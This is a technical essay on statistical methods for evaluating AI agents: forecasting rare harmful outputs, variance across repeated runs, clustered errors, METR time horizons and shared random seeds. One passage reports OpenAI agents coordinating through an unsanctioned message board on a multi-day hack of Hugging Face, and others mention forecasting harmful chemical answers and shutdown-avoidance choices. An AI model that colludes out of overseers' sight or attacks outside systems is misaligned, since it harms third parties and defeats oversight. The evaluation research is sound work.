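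Littlewood and Strigini examine possible sources of such knowledge. A development method's perfect record provides only limited evidence. For an observer who starts from ignorance, n successes in n projects give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, or about 92% after ten. The projects must also be similar in the relevant respects, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Several teams can write separate versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its environment, which may not match reality. Combining these kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

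*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass/fail record doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in a million for a query that the model has refused every time.

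One method for forecasting rare failures converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores, it then estimates the share of queries that score above it. The logarithm of this share, plotted against the score, often falls close to a straight line, which the method extends to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, explains why to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms, and for the Gumbel form the line is straight.

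The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 10 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁹, one in 100 has one above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third each time, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, although the evaluator has seen nothing above 0.01%.

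Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, that the model would give a particular harmful answer. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for forecasts from the line.

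According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. Underestimating in a third of cases also falls far short of the guarantee that a finite-sample bound provides.

The experiment closest to agents used multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, along with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points when no evaluation prompt had pushed the probability above 50%. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not match behaviour in open-ended situations. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew evaluation and deployment queries from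 the same distribution.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives two conditions for the forecast. The line must stay straight as far as the deployment scale, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of task that produce the highest scores. One of the paper's experiments shows why the second condition is hard to meet. An agent moves through simulated grid layouts, about 0.15% of which contain many traps. A sample of 96 layouts contains none of these 87% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts almost always contains at least one. When the sample misses them, the line describes only the ordinary layouts and can badly underestimate the worst case.

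The same thing happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to show a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the evaluation set.

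To fix this, they train the model until the line predicts its worst scores. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in the grid task. On the WildChat prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk, so they advise checking the trained model with measurements that were not used in training.

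Another way to study rare outputs is to make them more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers without systematic error, and it took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

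Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case on unseen queries. The predictions were good, but the test was easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and put a random 30% of the rewordings in the evaluation set, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set in other words. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

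### Average and worst-case claims

Even a very low failure rate is an average. Random testing can support the claim that an agent adds fewer than 1% of number pairs wrongly. The claim that it adds every pair correctly is about the worst case, so a single wrong sum refutes it.

Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only the model's responses, cannot in general certify correctness over a whole combinatorial family of tasks, such as all sums of two numbers up to a certain length. Suppose an evaluator wants to know, to within M, how many of the N tasks in a family a model gets wrong. A coin toss decides whether the model is perfect or fails on a block of 2M + 1 neighbouring tasks with a random starting point. She can choose her T queries however she likes, but until she sees a wrong answer she has no clue where the block might be, so her chance of hitting it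 is at most T(2M + 1)/N.

If the chance that she tests a task in the block is at most 1/4, she sees a clean record at least 3/4 of the time even when the model is flawed. Whatever number of errors she then reports is off by more than M for at least one of the two models. If the two models are equally likely, she therefore fails with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Considering only simple models does not help, because a program can check whether a task is in the block with just two comparisons.

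Even a very large test can miss rare failures. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to add two numbers below 2²⁰ (roughly a million). If a model gets a block of 2,001 of these sums wrong, an evaluator who makes 137 million queries still has at least a 75% chance of missing all of them. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, because a clean record on 137 million randomly drawn sums would limit the error rate only to about 2 in 100 million, and this model's error rate is about 2 in a billion.

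The theorem shows that for any given test of this size, some model has errors that the test misses, but not that this happens with trained agents. Wu and colleagues prove it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and expect similar results for neural networks.

A worst-case claim becomes testable if a model that is wrong on any task must be wrong on many. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests.

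Mechanical engineers can often test a part under more stress than it will meet in use, and expect a part that survives to cope with less. Littlewood and Strigini note that this reasoning depends on continuity, which software normally lacks. Language models seem to lack it too. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully to one request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 28%.

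## How many independent observations does an agent evaluation contain?

In the bounds so far, n is the number of independent episodes. Evaluators often run each task several times. With 500 tasks and ten runs of each, an evaluator has 5,000 episodes and must decide what to enter for n. If she wants the agent's average on those 500 tasks, n is 5,000, provided the runs do not affect one another. If she wants its average on further tasks of the same kind, the 5,000 episodes are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, because she learns little about other tasks from ten runs of one task.

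### The variance of a repeated test

Let p_i be the agent's success rate on task i. A single pass/fail run of that task has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of m independent runs has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m. The success rates also differ from task to task. The law of total variance adds these two sources together, so the average score on a randomly drawn task has variance V_task + V_run/m. Here V_task is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and V_run is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over tasks. The agent's overall score is the mean of n such task averages, which are independent if the tasks are, so

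Var(S_obs) = V_task/n + V_run/(nm).

V_task/n is the variance from sampling tasks, and V_run/(nm) is the variance from run-to-run variation. With infinitely many runs per task, only V_task/n would remain. That term drops out if the claim covers only the tasks in the evaluation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition for question-answering benchmarks and works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. V_task is then 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. Compared with running each question once, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

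### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each pair at two sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Ten complete runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 episodes with 1.88 million tool calls.

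Most published results come from one run per task. Across ten runs of each configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed between runs. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

The range grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. A developer who changes nothing and tests again therefore has about a one in twelve chance of seeing the score rise by 3 points or more.

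The runs diverge almost immediately. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent at its usual temperature, the median first differing token was the fifth, about 0.5% of the way through. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file, and broke the program by inserting the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

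Bjarnason and colleagues plausibly expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but they did not compare scores on short and long tasks. Early divergence does not by itself make scores vary, because two runs can follow different paths to the same correct repair. Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved an estimated 49.1% of the tasks five times out of five.

### What 5,000 episodes are worth

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a mean score of 34.4% over ten runs, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. These two numbers are enough to separate V_task from V_run. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so the squared standard deviation, 0.015², estimates V_run/500, which makes V_run about 0.11. For pass/fail scores, V_task and V_run add up to S(1 − S), here 0.226, so V_task is also about 0.11.

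The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points. The last column treats every episode as if it came from a fresh task.

| Runs per task | For these 500 tasks | For further tasks | All episodes counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

With ten runs per task, the usual formula gives 0.7 points for further tasks instead of the correct 1.6, and this understatement grows with every additional run. Miller warns against pooling runs this way because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

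The figure of 1.6 is approximate, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation. If the true value were 1.0 points, more of the variance would lie between tasks, and the standard error with ten runs would be 1.9.

The right sample size for a finite-sample bound also depends on the claim. For a claim about further tasks, the evaluator can enter the 500 task averages in Hoeffding's bound, which gives ±6.1 points at 95% confidence. Repeating each task more often doesn't narrow this bound, because it has to cover an agent whose runs of the same task always agree. If she enters all 5,000 runs instead, she gets ±1.9 points, which is valid only for the average on the listed tasks.

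The same limit applies to comparisons between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. Their calculation includes only run-to-run error, so it applies only to improvements on these 500 tasks.

To claim that one agent is better on further tasks, the evaluator also has to allow for differences in which tasks are hard for each agent. Miller recommends subtracting the two agents' scores task by task and computing the standard error of the differences. This removes the effect of difficulty that both agents share, and it needs no extra data if they have taken the same test. Suppose two agents each have a V_task of 0.11 and their success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. Even with unlimited runs of each task, the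 standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the evaluator can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. With a correlation of 0.9, as might hold for two versions of one agent, she could detect differences of about 2 points.

### Intraclass correlation

The share of the variance that lies between tasks is called the intraclass correlation:

ρ = V_task/(V_task + V_run).

It is also the correlation between the scores of two runs on the same randomly drawn task. At ρ = 0, every task has the same success rate and a repeated run is as informative as a new task. At ρ = 1, the agent either always passes a task or always fails it, and repeated runs are worthless. In between, nm episodes carry as much information about further tasks as

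nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

episodes on separate tasks. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym has a ρ of about 0.5, so its 5,000 episodes are worth about 900. More runs could never bring the figure above n/ρ, or about 1,000.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated ρ for agents that answer questions with web search. They ran most agents 64 times on each question. The questions were the 165 in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and 50 from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

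Their results show how large the pooling error can be. GPT-4o with search answered 22.7% of the 53 easiest GAIA questions correctly. Their general formula for the standard error divides by all 3,392 episodes, which would give a 95% interval of ±1.4 points. The interval in their results table is ±8.7 points, consistent with their separate formula for the two variances. With ρ at 0.56, the 3,392 episodes provide only as much information as about 93 independent episodes.

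Mustahsan and colleagues also propose ρ as a measure of an agent's consistency, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if ρ rises too. This is hard to accept, because ρ depends on the spread of task difficulty as well as on the agent, and whether a gain is real depends on its standard error instead. On the hardest GAIA questions, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, from which they conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their figures imply a V_run of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's ρ was low mostly because it failed nearly every question, which left little variance between tasks.

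They recommend at least 32 runs per task for complex questions, because their estimate of ρ for GPT-4o on the hardest level fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of that fall seems to come from their formula, which estimates V_task from the observed task averages even though these also contain run-to-run noise of V_run/m. Subtracting V_run/m would remove most of the fall, so an evaluator with enough tasks can get a usable estimate from a few runs of each.

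A fixed budget of episodes fixes nm, and therefore V_run/(nm), so the variance is smallest when the evaluator uses as many tasks as possible. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that V_task is five times V_run, a larger ratio than any in their own data, but the reduction is still 65% if the two variances are equal. One run on each of 400 tasks would lower the standard error further. Repeated runs make sense when there are no more tasks to add, or when the evaluator wants to know how reliable the agent is on each task.

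### pass@k and pass^k

An average score does not show whether an agent solves a third of the tasks every time or every task a third of the time. Two other measures do. The first, written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passed a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

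pass^k: C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages over tasks. An agent that passed a task in 4 of 10 runs gets a pass@5 of 97.6% on it, because only 6 of the 252 possible choices of five runs contain no success. Its pass^5 is zero, since it never succeeded five times.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had a 34.4% success rate, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If the agent always passed the same tasks, both would be 34.4%. The observed values lie between these extremes, as one would expect with ρ near 0.5. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was steadier, with an average of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

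The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If a company can check repairs automatically and discard the bad ones, pass@5 describes what the company would get from five attempts. If an agent handles a customer's bookings without supervision, pass^5 is more relevant. Bjarnason and colleagues call the two measures optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but each is a separate quantity with its own sampling error, not a confidence limit on the average score. The sample of 500 tasks limits the precision of both.

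### Tasks that share a repository or template

Tasks can also depend on one another. Suppose the coding agent's 100 tasks come from ten repositories, ten from each. If the agent has trouble with one repository's build system, it may fail most of the ten tasks there. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks from the same repository, the 100 tasks are equivalent to 100/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36 independent ones. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is then 6.7 points instead of 4.0. If the tasks instead came from ten templates, with only names and numbers changed, the correlation could be close to 1, and the 100 tasks would be equivalent to barely more than ten independent ones.

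Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, correct for this without requiring the evaluator to know the correlation. Within each cluster (here, a repository), she adds up the differences between the task scores and the overall average, and squares the sum. She adds these squares over all clusters, takes the square root, and divides by n:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_clusters ( Σ_tasks (score − S_obs) )² ).

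If tasks in a cluster tend to succeed and fail together, their differences have the same sign and the square of their sum is large. If the tasks' outcomes are unrelated, the differences largely cancel, and the result is about the same as with the usual formula.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so each question provided about a ninth of the information of an independent one. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. It would have been about 3.2 if the models had always answered each problem equally well in all ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Miller measured the factor of three for related questions, although *evalci* (2026), a software library for such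 calculations, cites it as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly.

The formula is an approximation that needs many clusters, and with only ten repositories its result tends to be too small. If the repositories are random draws and contribute equally many tasks, the evaluator can get a finite-sample guarantee by treating each repository's average as one observation. Hoeffding's bound with n = 10 then gives ±43 points. A guarantee this wide is almost useless, but ten repositories do provide little information about all the others.

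She does not need the correction if her claim covers only these ten repositories and she drew the tasks at random within each. As with repeated runs, the number of independent observations depends on whether she wants to generalize to more runs of these tasks, more tasks from these repositories, or new repositories.

### Few tasks where they matter most

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its suite and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from this time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It depends most on tasks near that length, because the agent passes nearly all the much shorter tasks and fails nearly all the much longer ones.

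METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have success rates around 50%, ρ is about 0.67, and six runs of a task are worth about 1.4 independent episodes.

METR accounts for this by computing its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then runs (METR, 2026). In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. Each estimate lies within the other's interval, so the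 change was within the bootstrap's margin of error.

Stronger models soon reached the limit of what the enlarged suite could measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Running each six times would give 30 episodes, but if Mythos behaved on them as GPT-5 did near its own horizon, they would be equivalent to about seven independent episodes. Shorter tasks also help fit the curve, but they constrain its upper part only if its assumed shape is right.

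The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because resampling tasks and runs does not account for errors in METR's estimates of human completion times. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR called measurements in this range unstable and did not give precise values above 16 hours.

METR revised the measurement in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new version adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. For models at this level, adding a few more long tasks should narrow the interval more than adding many more runs of the old tasks.

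### Episodes that affect one another

The formulas above allow for similarity between tasks, but they assume that one episode does not affect another. Anthropic notes that agents modify their environment as they work. If the evaluator does not restore a clean copy after each episode, the coding agent may find a file it repaired in an earlier run. One success then makes the next more likely, so repeated runs of a task are no longer independent, even given the task.

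Episodes can also share conditions even when they don't affect one another. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's runs of a coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on six configurations of computing resources. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous configurations. An evaluator who reports the configuration can treat it as part of the system she tested. If she wants to know how the agent performs on other machines, all her episodes share the same unknown error, and adding tasks or runs on the same configuration won't reduce it.

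Even weak dependence matters if it links every pair of episodes. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two episodes, 5,000 episodes estimate the average score only as precisely as 98 independent ones would, and a million do no better than 100. The evaluator cannot detect this dependence from the scores, because a shared influence shifts them all without changing the differences between them. Clustered standard errors do not help, because if all episodes belong to one cluster, the differences from the average add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero.

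Communication between agents can create such a dependence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Episodes connected in this way are not independent observations. Suppose 1,000 agents each complete one episode without a failure. If the episodes were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the agents coordinated so closely that either all of them failed or none did, the 1,000 episodes would amount to a single observation, and the bound would be 95%.

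The true number of observations in such a test is between 1 and 1,000, and it can't be determined from the scores alone. The messages can also change each agent's chance of success, so the average score may no longer estimate how an agent performs alone. An evaluator who wants to study communicating agents can run several unconnected groups and count each group as one observation, so ten groups of 100 agents would give an n of 10.

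## What does fixing the random seeds achieve?

Repeated runs of a task can give different results because both the agent and its environment involve randomness. An evaluator who reuses the same random seeds can repeat an episode or expose two agents to the same chance events. This can make a comparison between the two agents more precise, but the gain shrinks once they start to act differently. Reusing seeds does not make a single agent's score a better estimate of its expected score, because the seeds are a random sample.

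### Sources of randomness in an episode

| Source | How to fix it | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | keep a written list | tasks that arrive from real users |
| Starting state | restore a saved copy | live websites, physical robots |
| Environment's responses | supply the simulator's random numbers | real servers, effects of timing |
| Agent's sampling | supply the sampler's random numbers | hosted models without a seed setting |
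| Simulated user | same as for the agent, if it is a language model | real people |
| Grader | use a fixed check, such as software tests | human graders, unseeded model graders |
| Hardware | keep the machine, software and workload the same | shared servers |

Timing affects even a closed test environment. Bjarnason and colleagues list timing and tool execution as possible sources of variation in their software-repair runs. For example, a correct repair can fail on a slow machine because the software tests time out.

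An evaluator can record a live website's responses and replay them later, but this fails when an agent requests a page that wasn't recorded. She can also run two agents side by side so that both see roughly the same version of the site. This gives some of the benefit of a shared seed without controlling the randomness.

### Turning an episode into a deterministic function

An ordinary simulator takes the current state s and the agent's action a, draws random numbers internally, and returns the next state. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 2000) instead uses a simulator that takes the random number p as a third input. It returns the next state g(s, a, p), which is always the same for the same three inputs.

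Suppose a coding agent requests a software package from a simulated server that times out with probability 1/3. The evaluator draws p uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The function g returns a timeout if p is at most 1/3 and the package otherwise, so the probability of a timeout is still 1/3.

The same idea works for a whole episode:

1. Before the episode, the evaluator draws a starting state s and a list of random numbers p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
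2. She treats the list as part of the state, which becomes (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …). The agent sees only s.
3. When the agent takes action a, the simulator uses up the first number, and the state becomes (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …).
4. This continues until the episode ends and receives its score.

Fixing the random seeds moves all of the environment's randomness into the starting state. The agent still meets each situation with the same probability as in the original environment, so its expected score is unchanged. If the agent's choices are deterministic, its score depends only on its policy and the random numbers drawn in advance.

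Ng and Jordan call a starting state with its list of numbers a scenario. The evaluator draws n scenarios once and reuses them for every agent. Suppose one list begins with 0.20, which causes a timeout, and 0.71, which doesn't. An agent that gives up after a timeout fails, while an agent that retries once gets the package and passes. Each agent will get the same result every time this scenario is repeated. Over all possible lists, the first agent passes 2/3 of the time and the second 8/9, as they would with an ordinary simulator.

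For an agent chosen in advance, the n scenarios are still n independent draws, so Hoeffding's bound has the same width as before. Ng and Jordan introduced the method to search for good policies, which adds a problem because the policy is then chosen by its results on the same scenarios.

Most simulators need only a small change, because a program that calls a random number generator can take those numbers as input instead. A physical system does not readily allow this, because the evaluator cannot choose its random outcomes, even if she can reset it to any state.

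### The Gumbel-max trick

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The Gumbel-max trick turns such a choice into a deterministic function of random numbers. Let option i have probability wᵢ. For each option, the evaluator draws a number Uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and converts it to a Gumbel number, Gᵢ = −ln(−ln Uᵢ). The model then chooses the option with the highest total

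ln wᵢ + Gᵢ.

This total equals −ln((−ln Uᵢ)/wᵢ), so the option with the highest total is the one with the smallest (−ln Uᵢ)/wᵢ. That value has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate wᵢ. Among several such events whose rates add up to 1, event i comes first with probability wᵢ. The trick therefore leaves the model's choice probabilities unchanged.

Here three agents choose between the same three commands with the same Gumbel numbers. Each cell gives the total, with the agent's probability for that command in brackets.

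| Command | Gumbel number | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | −0.19 | −0.88 (50%) | −0.98 (45%) | −0.41 (80%) |
| Search | 0.67 | −0.53 (30%) | −0.38 (35%) | −1.63 (10%) |
| Run the tests | 0.37 | −1.24 (20%) | −1.24 (20%) | −1.94 (10%) |

The first two agents search, while the third opens a file. The second agent had to search because it finds searching more likely, relative to each alternative, than the first agent does. In general, another agent switches to a different option only if it finds that option more likely, relative to the first agent's choice, than the first agent did. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) use this property to couple language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already works this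 way.

Wang and colleagues apply the Gumbel-max trick to the environment. Before the episode begins, they draw a Gumbel number for every possible next state at every step. An evaluator who does this for both the environment and the agent's sampling can write the whole episode as a function of the policy and a table of random numbers.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Let A and B be two agents' scores on the same randomly drawn task. The variance of their difference is

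Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if the agents tend to pass and fail together. Suppose there are 500 tasks and each score has a variance of 0.25. If the agents take separate sets of tasks, the covariance is zero and the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/500), or 3.2 percentage points. If they take the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.125 and the standard error falls to √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 1,000 tasks per agent to get the same standard error.

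Pairing does not narrow every finite-sample bound. Hoeffding's bound does not depend on the variance, so for 500 differences, each between −1 and 1, it gives ±12.1 points regardless of the correlation.

For pass/fail scores, an exact test does benefit from pairing. Suppose the new version of an agent passes 75 tasks that the old version fails, the old version passes 50 that the new one fails, and they get the same result on the other 375. If the versions were equally good and the tasks were independent draws, each of the 125 differing tasks would be equally likely to favour either version. A split at least as uneven as 75 to 50 would then occur about 3% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the two totals would compare a difference of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2 and get a p-value of about 0.11.

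### What a shared seed adds

Pairing by task removes only the effect of shared difficulty. A shared seed can also remove some of the run-to-run variation within each task. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two agents' success rates on task i. The covariance then has two parts:

Cov(A, B) = Cov(aᵢ, bᵢ) + average over tasks of Cov(A, B on task i).

If each agent has its own seed, the second part of the covariance is zero. The printed formula from Corvelo Benz and colleagues for the benefit of sharing randomness uses the total covariance. It should use only the second part, because shared difficulty reduces the variance whether or not the agents share a seed.

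In the example with 500 tasks, suppose half of each score's variance is run-to-run variation, as was roughly the case for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym. Pairing by task can then give the two agents' scores a correlation of at most 0.5, even if both agents have the same success rate on every task. If a shared seed also gives their scores a correlation of 0.4 within each task, the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.7 points. With separate seeds, the evaluator would need about 1.7 runs per task for the same precision.

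In the simulated package server, for example, the agent that retries after a timeout passes whenever the other agent does, provided they use the same list of numbers. Sharing the list reduces the variance of the difference from 0.32 to 0.17.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how many samples shared seeds save when language models give single replies. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times, each time with a new seed that all the models shared. On college computer science questions, sharing seeds let a comparison of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, reach the same error with 40% fewer samples. The saving was up to 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed version of it, and practically zero for very different ones.

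Smaller savings were common even within one model family. Sharing randomness saved at least 10% of the samples for about 61% of pairs of Qwen models on mathematics problems, 40% on the computer science questions and 32% on programming problems. The method also requires the compared models to have essentially the same vocabulary, so it is best suited to comparing versions of one model.

### Why rankings can change

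A shared seed does not change the expected difference in average scores, because each model still produces every reply with its usual probability. However, it can change win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's reply to another's.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare six Llama models on 500 questions from chatbot users, with ten seeds per question. With separate seeds, an 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared seeds, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone. For a similar pair of Qwen models, sharing seeds broke a tie for second place narrowly in favor of the compressed version.

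They explain the effect with three models that answer two prompts. On the first prompt, the models give the preferred answer 40%, 48% and 50% of the time, and on the second 100%, 90% and 89%. The first model has the highest average, 70%, followed by the third with 69.5% and the second with 69%. With shared randomness, the win rates give the same order. With independent randomness, the third model ranks highest and the first ranks lowest. On the first prompt, where all the models are near 50%, independent sampling produces many wins by luck, which outweigh the first model's advantage on the second.

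Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that apparent advantages in existing rankings may therefore come from randomness, but that seems too strong as a general conclusion. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question gets independently sampled replies, and the ordinary win rate correctly describes how often that person would prefer one chatbot's reply to the other's. For pass/fail scores, the evaluator can avoid the problem by counting each tie as half a win. The ranking then depends only on the average scores, whose expected values are the same with or without shared seeds.

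### When agents act differently

A shared seed loses much of its effect once two agents take different actions. If one agent makes an extra request to the package server, that request uses up a random number that the other agent will use for its next choice. After that, the two agents no longer get the same random numbers at corresponding steps.

The evaluator can prevent this problem by keeping a separate list of random numbers for each purpose. The third package request then always uses the third number on the package list, however many tokens the agent has written. Separate lists can't restore the connection between the agents' own choices, because if one agent is editing a file while the other is still searching for it, the same Gumbel numbers apply to different situations.

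Language-model agents usually diverge early, as Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs did. Those runs did not share seeds. A shared seed would delay the first difference, but two different agents will still eventually choose different commands. After that, the gain comes mainly from the shared task, the starting state and any environmental events that still affect both agents.

Sharing a seed can even make a comparison less precise. Suppose a random number determines which of two servers is down in each run, and an agent passes only if its server works. If one agent uses the first server and the other uses the second, exactly one of them passes each time they share a seed. The variance of the difference is 1, compared with 0.5 for separate seeds. With 500 tasks, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.5 points. An evaluator can check for this by running several shared seeds per task and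 calculating the covariance between the agents' results within tasks.

### Why temperature 0 is not repeatable

At temperature 0, a language model always outputs its most probable token, so it uses no random numbers. Its replies can still vary, because small rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

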